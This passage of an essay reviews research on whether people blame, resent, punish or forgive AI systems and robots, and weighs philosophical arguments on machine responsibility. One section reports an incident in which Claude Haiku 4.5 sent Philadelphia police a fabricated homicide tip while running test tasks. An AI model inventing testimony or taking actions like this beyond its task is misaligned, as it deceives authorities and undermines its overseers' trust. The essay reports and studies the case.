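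Their third study comes closest to changing agency alone. Its 282 participants read about a humanoid military robot with either better or worse sensors, navigation and target recognition. The better robot also needed less human oversight. During a raid, in circumstances that weren't fully clear, the robot fired its machine gun and a girl later died. Participants rated the more sophisticated robot 1.09 points higher for agency and blamed it 0.58 points more (3.53 against 2.95). This is again about half a point of blame for each point of agency, so the correlations in the earlier studies probably reflect a real effect. Participants blamed the commanding officer and the robot's operator much more than the robot, and the blame each of them received was similar whichever robot had fired.

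Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) found in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* that agency can even protect a machine from blame. They had 48 young adults in Japan play ten rounds of a money game with a human, a small robot and a computer in turn. In each round, both players chose either to ask for more or to give way. If only one asked, that player won 100 yen and the other won 20. If both asked, they each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, they won nothing. The partner's choices came in a random order, whatever the participant did. The researchers also told participants, falsely, that earlier players had averaged 500 yen, so everyone ended up disappointed.

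Participants then rated how responsible they and their partner were for the poor result. Those who saw more experience in the robot held it more responsible relative to themselves (a correlation of 0.34), while those who saw more agency in it held it less responsible (−0.43). Kawai and colleagues suggest that planning and memory are useful in such a game, so participants who thought the robot was clever suspected that they had played badly themselves. That explanation makes sense when nobody knows who caused a failure, but not when the cause is known, as in the case of the rod through a worker's shoulder.

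The link with experience is harder to interpret. In this sample, ratings for morality went together with pain and fear rather than planning, so the experience score partly measured whether the robot seemed to have a moral sense. Participants may have held it responsible because they thought it should have known better. The researchers report no such links for the computer, but its correlations were in the same direction (0.28 for experience and −0.23 for agency). With only 48 people, the study can't show that robots and computers differ in this respect.

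An older experiment is consistent with all three but doesn't distinguish between them. In Shank and DeSanti's *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (2018), participants read about seven real events, such as a beauty contest in which an AI judge picked mostly light-skinned winners. The AI's decision had a morally bad outcome in some versions but not others. The bad outcome made participants see the AI as more in the wrong, but not the organisation, the programmer or the users. Participants who saw more mind in the AI also thought it had acted more wrongly and more intentionally. Shank and DeSanti treated mind as a single quality in this analysis, so their result doesn't show which dimension mattered.

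| Study | More agency | More experience |
|---|---|---|
| Joo, Study 1 | slightly more blame | more blame |
| Dawtry and Callan | more blame | no clear link, but hardly any experience seen |
| Kawai and colleagues, robot | less blame | more blame |

The second prediction, that agency matters more for blame than experience does, holds for accidents involving machines that nobody thinks can feel. It fails in the other two studies and in one analysis of the 2025 ratings of real AI systems. The weaker claim, that more agency leads to more blame, has good experimental support when the machine clearly did the harm. None of these studies made a machine seem more able to feel while keeping its agency the same, so the causal role of experience is still a guess.

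The fourth prediction, that a machine gets less blame if it looks able to suffer, does worse. People who saw more experience in an AI should then have blamed it less, but they blamed it more in Joo's first study and in the money game. The AIs with personalities also got more blame. A defender of typecasting could reply that Tay and Tony didn't suffer in these stories, and that having a dog and a favourite film doesn't make a character an obvious victim. The extra agency in the biographies might also have hidden a small reduction in blame. Both points are fair, but they only explain why the prediction might have failed here, and none of these studies supports it.

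### Where an AI's blame goes when jurors can't blame it

Joo tested for scapegoating by making the AI a more attractive target. Nguyen and colleagues removed the AI to see who would get its blame. Their participants were the 199 mock jurors whose verdicts showed that most people don't blame an AI when they can blame someone else. If the AI had been shielding the company, its share of the blame should go back to the company.

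Those verdicts came from the first of three phases. In the second, the researchers told the jurors that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that ran the AI. In the last phase, the jurors learned some legal rules about compensation and divided the fault once more.

A quarter of first-phase verdicts put fault on the AI, with shares ranging from 2% to 100%, the full amount in two verdicts. In a clear case of scapegoating, one juror gave the AI 65% for deleting a shop's data and no separate share to the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% for the same act but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

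Three jurors who started from identical verdicts in the case of a leaked manuscript show what could happen next. At first, they all gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, they ended up far apart:

| | Victim | Company | User | Most the victim could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
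| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The first juror moved all the AI's fault to the company. The second scaled up the other parties' shares proportionally to total 100%. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim or the user took on some of its fault. This figure has the same weakness as Joo's percentages, because the second juror counts towards it just for scaling everything up. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also compared each verdict with one scaled up in proportion. By that measure, the victim or the user took on extra fault in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). So most jurors who blamed the AI didn't simply treat its fault as the company's, and a sizeable minority shifted more of it to the victim or the user than scaling up would explain.

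This doesn't prove that the AI had been taking blame that belonged to the company. Jurors may have seen the AI's fault as partly the user's, for instance because the user gave it the instructions. Everyone also judged the cases first with the option to blame the AI and then without it, and the researchers reminded them of their earlier answers. A separate group that never had that option would have shown more directly how much blame the company avoids when people can blame the AI.

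Blame depended heavily on what the people and the company had done. When the AI was left out, the man who had followed a diet plan despite a warning about his kidneys got 64.3% of the fault for his own illness. The shop owner who hadn't backed up his data got 41.2%. In the case where a scammer used a fake recording to stage a kidnapping, the researchers had written the story to suggest 80% for the fan who made the recordings, 20% for the victims and nothing for the company. The average verdict was close to that. In the manuscript case, blame was split almost evenly between the company and the user on average, with about 10% for the author.

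Every story set the loss at $100,000, so the jurors could affect the victim's compensation only through the percentages of blame they assigned. Under the most common kind of rule in the experiment, victims lose compensation in proportion to their share of the blame, and the figures in the last column of the table follow from this rule. Shifting blame from the AI to the victim therefore reduces the victim's compensation. If the blame shifts to a user who can't pay, the victim may lose that money too, unless the law lets victims collect the full amount from any party at fault.

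Some jurors learned harsher rules in the last phase, such as one under which a victim with even 1% of the fault gets nothing. A calculator on the screen showed what each verdict would pay. Under these rules, only 10 of 258 verdicts changed enough to cross the line at which a rule would start or stop applying, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only the ordinary rules. So jurors seldom used their findings of fault to protect the victim's money, even when they could see the exact amount.

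### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

All these studies give people a list of parties and ask about each one. After a real incident the public has no such list, and people may not mention the machine at all. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models did something that resembles the stories in these experiments, and people reacted rather differently.

Anthropic had assigned the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they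 didn't rule out sending forms. The site's system marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

The police aimed their demands at companies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) quotes a police statement saying that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a more pointed demand: "The company must strengthen its safeguards". Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police in October. The police called this delay, for which only the company could be to blame, "unacceptable".

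The police did describe the act as the AI's. They spoke of the seriousness of "an AI system presenting fabricated information" as if it came from a person who knew something about a murder. Landymore compared the model to an unscrupulous prankster, and Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to reduce "further misbehavior". All three attributed the act to Claude, and the police still held the company to account for it. This is closer to the free ratings in Joo's second study, where blame for the AI did not reduce blame for anyone else, than to dividing a fixed 100% of blame, where more for one party means less for another.

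It would be rash to read much more into the statement. A police department has to address someone who can act on its demands, and Claude can't agree to a new safeguard. Anthropic was also unusually easy to blame because it built the model, ran the test and wrote the instructions. There was no customer or outside programmer to share the blame, whereas Joo's participants had three or four human parties to choose from. Nobody was harmed, so the public had little reason to be angry with anyone. A survey of Philadelphians might have found some who blamed Claude as well.

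An organisation's account of a failure may affect blame more than the machine's personality does. Stanford's leaders offered the algorithm as the explanation for their vaccine list, and some of the protesters chanted against it. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own instructions along with what Claude had done, which made it hard to present the incident as the work of a rogue machine. A company that wanted a scapegoat would presumably start with its public account, but none of the experiments varied what the company says after the failure.

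## Blame, anger and punishment: which attitudes reach the machine?

The Stanford doctors who chanted "Algorithm sucks" sounded angry, but the experiments with Mia, Tay and Tony measured only how much fault or responsibility people assigned to the AI. Anger may not depend on the same things as blame. If Strawson's account applies to machines, people may blame a machine that seems to feel nothing, and perhaps want it punished, without being very angry at it.

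### Less outrage when an algorithm discriminates

Amazon once developed an algorithm to screen job applications, and it marked down applicants whose résumés contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, based eight studies on this case. In Study 2, 770 Americans read that a software company called AeonTech hired almost no women, because whoever screened the applications systematically gave women fewer stars than men. For half of the readers the screener was a human personnel specialist, and for the others it was a self-learning algorithm called SigmaEvalu8. They answered on scales from 0 to 100:

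| | Algorithm | Human | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was motivated by prejudice | 59.36 | 74.67 | 0.58 |
| Intended not to hire women | 54.13 | 74.77 | 0.69 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61.10 | 73.40 | 0.42 |

People were still outraged by the algorithm's discrimination, but less so. Five further experiments on race, age and gender discrimination found differences of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest came from about 1,500 people in Britain and the largest from only 122, so the true difference is probably nearer the lower figure. In two of the eight main studies, the researchers found no significant difference among the first few hundred participants, but found one after recruiting more. They had registered this step in advance, and the results remained significant after a correction for it, so the effect is probably real but fairly small.

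Ignorance about algorithms doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a study of 155 Norwegian technology workers, it was larger among those who said they knew more about AI.

It is less clear whom people were angry with. The researchers asked about "the algorithm's discriminatory actions" rather than the algorithm itself because they suspected that people might not see an algorithm as a possible target of outrage. A participant who was furious with AeonTech and felt nothing towards SigmaEvalu8 could still have agreed strongly.

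In Study 3, 458 people rated their outrage at the company after reading how it screened applicants and again after learning about the discrimination. Outrage rose from 11.42 to 60.15 when a human did the screening, and from 23.58 to 64.50 when an algorithm did. The rise was about eight points smaller with the algorithm, but final outrage was no lower because people had objected to the algorithm from the start. In Study 4, 211 people judged two discriminating companies side by side and were slightly more lenient towards the one that used an algorithm (54.44 against 59.74 for blame, punishment and anger combined).

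The company benefited much more from using an algorithm in Study 8, where 225 men judged a lawsuit against it. They rated its liability at 49.08 if an algorithm had discriminated and 66.58 if a human had. But they had been told that the women suing the company had to show intentional prejudice. Participants who saw less prejudice in the algorithm were therefore applying the legal test when they rated the company less liable, and their ratings are weak evidence of how angry they were.

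### Does the missing motive explain it?

Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged at an algorithm because it doesn't seem to dislike women. This is close to Strawson's view that resentment is a response to ill will. In Study 2, the difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers accounted for ratings of prejudice. Ratings collected in a single sitting can't establish cause and effect, so two later studies tried to change how prejudiced the algorithm seemed.

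In Study 6, 783 people read about a hiring algorithm at Amazon called CompNet or a human named Mr. Davie. Some learned that CompNet came from a firm known for treating women badly, and others that it came from a firm run by women and known for treating them well. These were the average ratings from 1 to 7:

| Who discriminated | Prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Davie | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| CompNet, sexist programmers | 5.05 | 5.83 |
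| CompNet, programmers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| CompNet, egalitarian programmers | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The algorithm caused as much outrage as the man when people learned that its programmers were sexist. This fits the explanation, but Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that learning about a sexist firm could have raised outrage directly, so people may have been angry with the programmers rather than the algorithm.

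Study 7 avoided this problem by not mentioning programmers. Its 737 participants read about SigmaEvalu8 either as a tool that calculates or as something "just like a human being" that develops its own tastes. The humanlike version seemed more prejudiced (59.79 against 46.42), but it caused no more outrage (51.83 against 52.12). If perceived prejudice drives outrage, a 13-point rise in prejudice should have increased outrage at least somewhat.

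The researchers suggest that two effects cancelled out, because people also trust and forgive humanlike machines more. Their evidence is that among participants who gave the same rating for prejudice, those who had read about the humanlike algorithm were less outraged. This calculation has the same weakness as the one about the abused robot George. The description of the humanlike algorithm mentioned its "humanlike preferences for a particular social category", which could have raised ratings of prejudice without changing anything else.

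Even the finding that people see algorithms as less prejudiced than humans may not always hold. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports the opposite from four studies with 1,252 people. So the evidence that people feel less outrage at algorithms is stronger than the evidence about why.

### Punishing a machine that isn't aware of anything

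The Norwegian workers were less outraged by the algorithm than by the man, but there was no clear difference in how strongly they wanted the algorithm discarded or the man fired. However, discarding a faulty program may be maintenance rather than punishment.

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked directly about punishment. Their 3,315 American participants read about an AI program, a robot or a human who caused harm in medicine or war while acting alone or under supervision. On a four-point scale that evidently ran from 0 to 3, they rated how responsible the culprit was, how much punishment it deserved and how aware it was of what it had done.

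| | AI or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to punish the machines about 60% as much as the humans, though they thought the machines had less than 30% as much awareness. They also wanted to punish others involved, such as the machine's supervisor or manufacturer, so they weren't punishing the machine in place of a person. A smaller, demographically representative sample gave similar results.

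On a scale that apparently ran from −2 to 2, the participants who judged machines doubted that punishment would give a machine what it deserved (−0.89) or deter it from future offences (−0.75), but they tended to think it could learn from what it had done wrong (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay damages, or have physical independence (−0.55), without which it is hard to see what a criminal sentence would take away.

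Lima and colleagues see a contradiction between wanting to punish machines and doubting that it would work. Part of this contradiction may come from averaging the answers of people who disagree. Answers about punishing machines varied more than if participants had picked each of the four options equally often, so many must have chosen the extremes. The researchers confirm that a significant number wanted no punishment at all. People who thought punishment would deter a machine tended to want more of it (a correlation of 0.34), as did those who thought it would serve as retribution (0.28). Still, most participants wanted some punishment regardless of what they thought it would achieve.

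Whether respondents thought machines could learn from their wrongs was unrelated to how much they wanted machines punished (−0.02), so they probably didn't mean retraining by "punishment". Lima and colleagues suggest that some people may want to punish a machine to teach other people that the act was wrong. That motive wouldn't require the machine to be aware of anything, and it belongs to the detached kind of punishment that Strawson distinguished from resentment.

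The comparison with humans is flawed because everyone who judged a machine first answered the questions about retribution, deterrence, reform and assets, while those who judged a human went straight to the story. The questions could have made punishing a machine seem pointless, or more sensible by presenting it as a serious option.

### A robot that knew the risk

People may be more willing to see guilt in a machine if they think it knew what it was doing. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The story varied in who Jarvis was (an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that "can make its own decisions") and in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. It also had two endings: either a dry season left many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted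 the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

Participants thought the act was about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, a man or a company. When they read that Jarvis knew about the pollution, they agreed that the robot knew, much as they did for the man and the company. They also rated other wordings, such as "knew" in quotation marks and "had information", but didn't favour these for the robot. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something.

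This is a strong conclusion to draw when the story includes the sentence "Jarvis knows this", since anyone who read it carefully would agree that Jarvis knew. Participants could also agree with all four wordings, so they never had to choose between a literal and a looser meaning.

The robot also scored about the same as the man and the company on *wanting* to pollute the groundwater. This seems to conflict with the finding that an algorithm appears less prejudiced than a human, but the story left little room for the robot to differ. Participants saw all three as reckless but not malicious. All the averages for wanting were below the midpoint, because readers had no reason to think that a potato grower wants to poison anyone.

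Surprisingly, participants in this experiment blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain prevented the harm. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, since people usually blame a drunk driver more if he hits someone than if he gets home safely. They suggest that once someone has been hurt, people want a human being to answer for it, and play down the robot's guilt so that they can keep looking for one. If Stuart and Kneer are right, people are less likely to let a company shift blame to its machine when the harm is serious.

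The evidence that harm reduced the robot's blame is weak. The fall in blame was barely significant when the robot knew the risk (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). Only about 45 people read each version about the robot. The evidence is better that the outcome affected the robot differently from the man and the company (p < 0.001), who both got more blame when people fell ill if they hadn't known the risk. So harm probably doesn't add to a robot's blame as it adds to a person's, but it may not reduce it either. The explanation is also untested, because participants rated only Jarvis. Those who read about the robot weren't asked whether the farming company deserved more blame when people fell ill.

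### Insults, bad calls and disobedience

*Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) covered six kinds of wrong: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression. These came from a theory that divides moral concerns into a few basic types. In the second study, each of 281 people read six one-sentence scenes, with either a machine as the culprit in all six or a human in all six. In one machine scene, a kiosk at a weight-loss business tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans. In others, a robot referee makes bad calls to help its favoured team, and a robot in a morgue leaves its spare battery charging on a dead body.

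| | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.56 |
| Blame (1 to 5) | 2.34 | 3.88 |
| Ability to change the outcome (1 to 4) | 2.01 | 3.60 |
| Judged intentional | 44.2% | 81.7% |

People condemned the acts almost equally whether a machine or a human did them, but they blamed the machines much less. A study that measured only how wrong people thought the act was would have found little difference. The lower blame fits the last two rows, which show that people thought the machines had less control over the outcome and usually hadn't acted on purpose.

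People judged machines and humans most differently when the wrong depended on social rank. In scenes where a machine defied authority, such as a robot turning its back while its user questioned its work, people judged that it had done nothing morally wrong in 39% of responses, compared with 18% for a human. A subordinate who walks away from his boss insults her, but people may see a robot that does the same as merely malfunctioning. Unfairness depends less on rank, because a bad call loses a team the match whoever makes it, and people thought unfair acts were equally wrong for machines and humans.

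Maninger and Shank also conclude that people blame a machine about as much as a human for direct harm. Their figures support this only after a statistical adjustment for how able, intentional and responsible the culprit seemed and how wrong the act was. Before the adjustment, machines got less blame than humans for all six kinds of wrong. The adjusted result may show how much people would blame a machine that seemed as capable and deliberate as a human, but most machines don't seem that way. The harmful acts in the study were also mild, such as insulting a woman and jabbing a dog, so they are a poor guide to how people react when a machine kills someone.

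People sometimes blame machines more than humans. Stuart and Kneer describe experiments by Malle and colleagues in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill only one. Participants blamed a machine more than a human for failing to divert it, apparently because they expect machines to save the greater number. When the researchers varied the robot's appearance, participants blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human. Only the more mechanical robots got extra blame. People can evidently hold a machine to a stricter rule without seeing more of a mind in it.

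Maninger and Shank's participants also rated the strength of their emotional reactions. The averages for the scenes ranged from 2.60 to 3.93 with machines and from 2.67 to 3.94 with humans. Emotion was about as strong for both, even though blame differed by a point and a half. But the rating covered any emotion, including disgust at the battery on the corpse, regardless of whom it was directed at.

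### Arguing with a robot over twenty dollars

To study resentment rather than indignation, researchers need a machine that wrongs the participants themselves. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues did this in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* with Robovie, the robot whose protests about a closet had won children's sympathy. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with it, ending in a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. According to Time, students had two minutes to find seven items, and Robovie always told them they had failed, however well they had done. If they objected, it gave replies such as "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that."

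Many students became visibly upset and confrontational, according to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*, and most argued with the robot, Robovie. Some accused it of lying or cheating. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) reports that 65% said in interviews that Robovie was at least partly to blame. On average, the students held it less accountable than they would a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

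If the students were arguing in earnest, many of them took Strawson's participant stance, at least for a few minutes. Calling Robovie a liar implies that it meant to deceive, which goes well beyond rating it at fault. The conversation beforehand may have prepared them for this. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that 92% had talked with the robot in ways the researchers classed as "rich" dialogue.

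But the students also had money at stake, and arguing with the judge was the obvious way to get it. Some may have been angry about losing, or at the researchers who had put a faulty judge in charge. Robovie also encouraged students to hold it accountable, telling one "I am responsible" in an exchange that Time printed. No student faced a human judge or an unfriendly machine, so the experiment can't show how much of the anger was due to the robot's apparent mind. With only 40 students, the share who would blame such a robot could plausibly be from about 50% to 80%.

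### Forgiveness and gratitude

For Strawson, to forgive someone is to give up resentment that the person had earned. On this view nobody can forgive a vending machine, because nobody had grounds to resent it. Signs that people forgive a machine would therefore be good evidence that they take the participant stance towards it.

The best-known study of the subject, *Robots at Work* by Yam, Bigman and colleagues, measured customer satisfaction rather than blame, anger or punishment. It proposed that people evaluate service robots more positively when the robots seem humanlike. In a field study at the world's first hotel staffed by robots, customers who saw more experience (the capacity to feel) in the robots were more satisfied, and service failures reduced their satisfaction less. Seeing more agency (the capacity to plan and act) had neither effect. A laboratory experiment in the same paper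 gave the same results.

This result comes closest so far to supporting the fourth prediction, that people blame a machine less if it looks able to suffer. Typecasting could explain it, but guests may also have minded mistakes less from robots they found endearing. The researchers measured satisfaction, and satisfied guests may have had no resentment to give up.

Workplace Insight (2021) covers research in which humanoid robots were criticised more than other robots for service failures, but people were more likely to forgive them if they apologised sincerely. On Strawson's account these two reactions are linked, because people forgive only what they could have resented. Typecasting doesn't predict the extra criticism if the humanoid robots also seemed better able to feel.

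The robot's role may matter as much as its apparent mind. An article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, suggests that people see robots as friends when the robots serve them, and as threats when the robots can criticise or replace them. The article lists a 2022 paper by Yam and others which, according to its title, found that workers are more spiteful to robot supervisors that seem more human. People may therefore be more patient with a robot waiter if it seems human, but more hostile to a robot boss that does.

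If people see little ill will in an algorithm, they should also see little good will in it, and so feel little gratitude. In the other half of Bigman and colleagues' Study 4, participants read about two companies that hired unusually many women, one because of an algorithm's ratings and the other because of a human's. Participants rated the company with the algorithm lower for praise, reward and their own happiness with its decisions (41.88 against 50.83). This is only indirect evidence about gratitude, because the participants were onlookers judging a company. Some may also have considered the ratings unfair, since they were systematically higher for women than for men.

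The table compares these results with what one would expect if people see low to moderate agency and very little experience in machines.

| Attitude | Expected | Found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame judgement | some, but less than for a human | usually less than for a human, though more in some trolley cases | good for some blame; the amount depends on the act and the question |
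| Anger | little | less outrage at biased hiring by an algorithm, but still a good deal; many students argued angrily with Robovie | good for the difference in outrage; weak on whether the machine is the target |
| Punishment | some, if it depends on agency | about 60% as much as for a human, despite little perceived awareness | large sample, but people disagreed widely and may have meant different things |
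| Forgiveness | little, because there is little to resent; more if the machine seems to feel | failures mattered less to customers who saw feeling in the robots | weak, because the measure was satisfaction |
| Gratitude | little | less praise for a company when an algorithm helped women | very weak, because nobody rated gratitude to the algorithm |

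## Does blame without sympathy fit what machines are, and what can design change?

In most of these experiments, people blamed machines, though less than they blamed humans, and had little sympathy for them. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on what it takes to deserve blame. If only something that can suffer deserves blame, then blaming a chatbot while believing it cannot suffer is unfair to it, or at least inconsistent.

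### Blaming something that can't be hurt

In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that such a being couldn't be a moral agent. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that the woman's pain was its reason for moving, since it has never felt pain. Véliz thinks the same is true of algorithms, whose "values" are at most items on a list with a number beside each. To deserve blame, someone must be able to respond to moral reasons, and in her view nobody can grasp those reasons without knowing what it is like to be hurt.

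One of Véliz's examples is advertising for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States. Algorithms find likely customers by looking for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. A salesman who did this would deserve blame, because he could see that he was preying on people and could resign. The algorithm can't judge whether its goal is worth pursuing, so she would blame the people who designed, commissioned and supervised it.

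Véliz is surely right about this algorithm, but the example doesn't show that feeling is what matters, because the algorithm also has no idea what a college or a debt is, and that alone would excuse it. A harder case is a chatbot that can explain in detail why such adverts harm people and then writes them anyway. Véliz would say that it doesn't understand its own explanation. That is plausible for cruelty, which is wrong because it hurts. It is less plausible for rigging an election or breaking a promise to someone who never finds out, because people can see what is wrong with these without imagining any pain.

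Psychopaths look like a counterexample, since they can feel pain but many people doubt they are full moral agents. Véliz answers that feeling is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that guilt and compassion may be necessary too. So even a machine that felt pain might not deserve blame.

Véliz also writes that people don't feel moral outrage against algorithms and that it wouldn't occur to them to punish one. The study by Lima, Cha and colleagues showed that this is wrong, or at least too strong, as a description of people. But Véliz, who calls punishing a robot "mere staging", is arguing about what machines deserve, so she can reply that people who want them punished are mistaken.

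Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what punishment involves. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible means treating them as a proper target of blame, and therefore of punishment, and that punishment must make its target suffer. An army could dock the aircraft's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the aircraft suffered. For it to count as punishment, we would also have to feel, if the aircraft later turned out to be innocent, that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

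On Sparrow's view, something can be a proper target of blame only if it is also a possible victim. This is compatible with typecasting, though it sounds like the opposite, because typecasting describes how people see wrongdoers and Sparrow is describing what a wrongdoer has to be.

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is from blame to punishment. People blame a friend for forgetting a birthday without thinking he should suffer for it. They also punish things that can't suffer. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, notes that we fine corporations even though they can't respond to a fine as a person would. Sparrow could answer that shareholders and managers feel the fine. But by that reasoning, fining a robot's owner would punish the robot, and it clearly doesn't.

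Sparrow doesn't think the blame simply passes to a human. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and the commanding officer didn't choose the target. He compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to control but understands too little to be responsible. He thinks a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

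In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models aren't responsible for what they write, and the argument doesn't depend on whether they can feel. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who look at it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's sentences. A woman who makes a promise understands it as her own and can later recognise that she broke it. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and neither statement binds it. Picking the next word partly at random doesn't amount to a choice either.

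The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police is a good test of this view. If Keshet is right, Claude produced a sentence that a police officer would have read as testimony, but it didn't lie, and the people who built and ran the system are responsible. This seems reasonable for a single sentence on a web form, but it is less obvious for a model that follows a plan for hours and corrects its own departures from it. Keshet replies that even a long chain of reasoning is a statistical selection of words. But a cell-by-cell description of a person's brain wouldn't mention promises either, so describing the mechanism doesn't settle whether the model has commitments. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict existing text, but developers now also train models on the results of the models' own attempts.

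If blame depends on whether something can make commitments, whether it can feel matters much less. A chatbot that could suffer but couldn't commit itself to anything would deserve sympathy and no blame, but people tend to blame machines without sympathizing with them.

### Acting on rules or reasons

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) requires much less for moral agency. It defines an agent as anything that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within a chosen threshold, and evil if any action crosses it. Suppose the threshold is that nobody already in debt should see adverts for a worthless degree. If the college algorithm learns from people's clicks and meets the other two conditions, it is an evil moral agent by this definition.

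Floridi and Sanders explicitly separate moral agency from responsibility. As Véliz explains, they hold that responsibility also requires the right intentions. They could therefore identify the algorithm as the source of the harm without holding it responsible, so their account doesn't support blaming it or being furious with it.

Tigard goes further and argues that people can hold machines responsible in some of the ways they hold each other responsible, though he concedes that this falls short of the responsibility we ascribe to people. We hold people responsible partly through sanctions that change their behavior, and these could work on a machine that learns, though he expects them to work less well on one more intelligent than humans. Retraining Claude after the false tip might count as holding it responsible in this limited sense. But someone taking Strawson's objective stance would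 also retrain it, without any resentment.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends blaming a machine that feels nothing more fully. The essay adds a motive for the bombing by Sparrow's aircraft, which is that the enemy recently faked a surrender and then attacked. It also supposes that engineers have given the aircraft "machine guilt", a painless internal state that registers that it did wrong and how badly, and changes its later decisions. When people condemn the bombing, the aircraft acknowledges its fault and reforms.

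According to the essay, blame has then served its purpose by marking the act as wrong and leading the wrongdoer to admit it. If we punish people to deter, teach or express condemnation, we could treat the aircraft in much the same way for the same reasons, and with fewer moral worries because the aircraft wouldn't suffer. The essay concedes that this might not strictly count as punishment, but questions whether that matters. Anyone who still wants the aircraft to suffer may just enjoy seeing wrongdoers in pain, which is a poor reason to punish humans too.

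Blame without sympathy would fit this aircraft exactly. But it is hard to say how machine guilt differs from ordinary error correction. A spam filter can also register a mistake and adjust, yet nobody thinks it deserves blame for losing an email. The aircraft's mistake is a moral one, but the essay's argument depends on the aircraft recognising it as moral, which again raises Véliz's question about what such recognition requires.

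The aircraft is also imaginary, and the essay limits its conclusion to future robots. Today's chatbots only partly meet its conditions. A user who tells off a chatbot usually gets an apology, but the complaint doesn't normally change the model the next user talks to.

These writers agree more than their arguments suggest. Véliz, Sparrow and Keshet would deny that an existing chatbot deserves moral blame, and neither Floridi and Sanders nor the essay in The Gradient claims that it does. Tigard would allow it only a limited kind of responsibility. People who say an AI was at fault can be right if they mean that it caused the harm or did its job badly, but on most of these accounts they are wrong to resent it.

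People are also right to withhold sympathy if machines feel nothing, but whether that is so is harder to say. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that machines can feel, and suspects that feeling may require a biological body. Anthropic is less sure that Claude feels nothing.

Ordinary judgements partly fit Véliz's view that blame requires feeling. Ladak and colleagues found a link between the experience and the moral agency that people see in an AI, as one would expect if people reason as Véliz does, but it is only a correlation. Her view also implies that a machine without feelings deserves no blame, yet participants in Dawtry and Callan's experiments blamed robots that they thought felt almost nothing. Even if people blamed only machines that seemed to feel, they could be wrong about what blame requires.

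### Can people help it?

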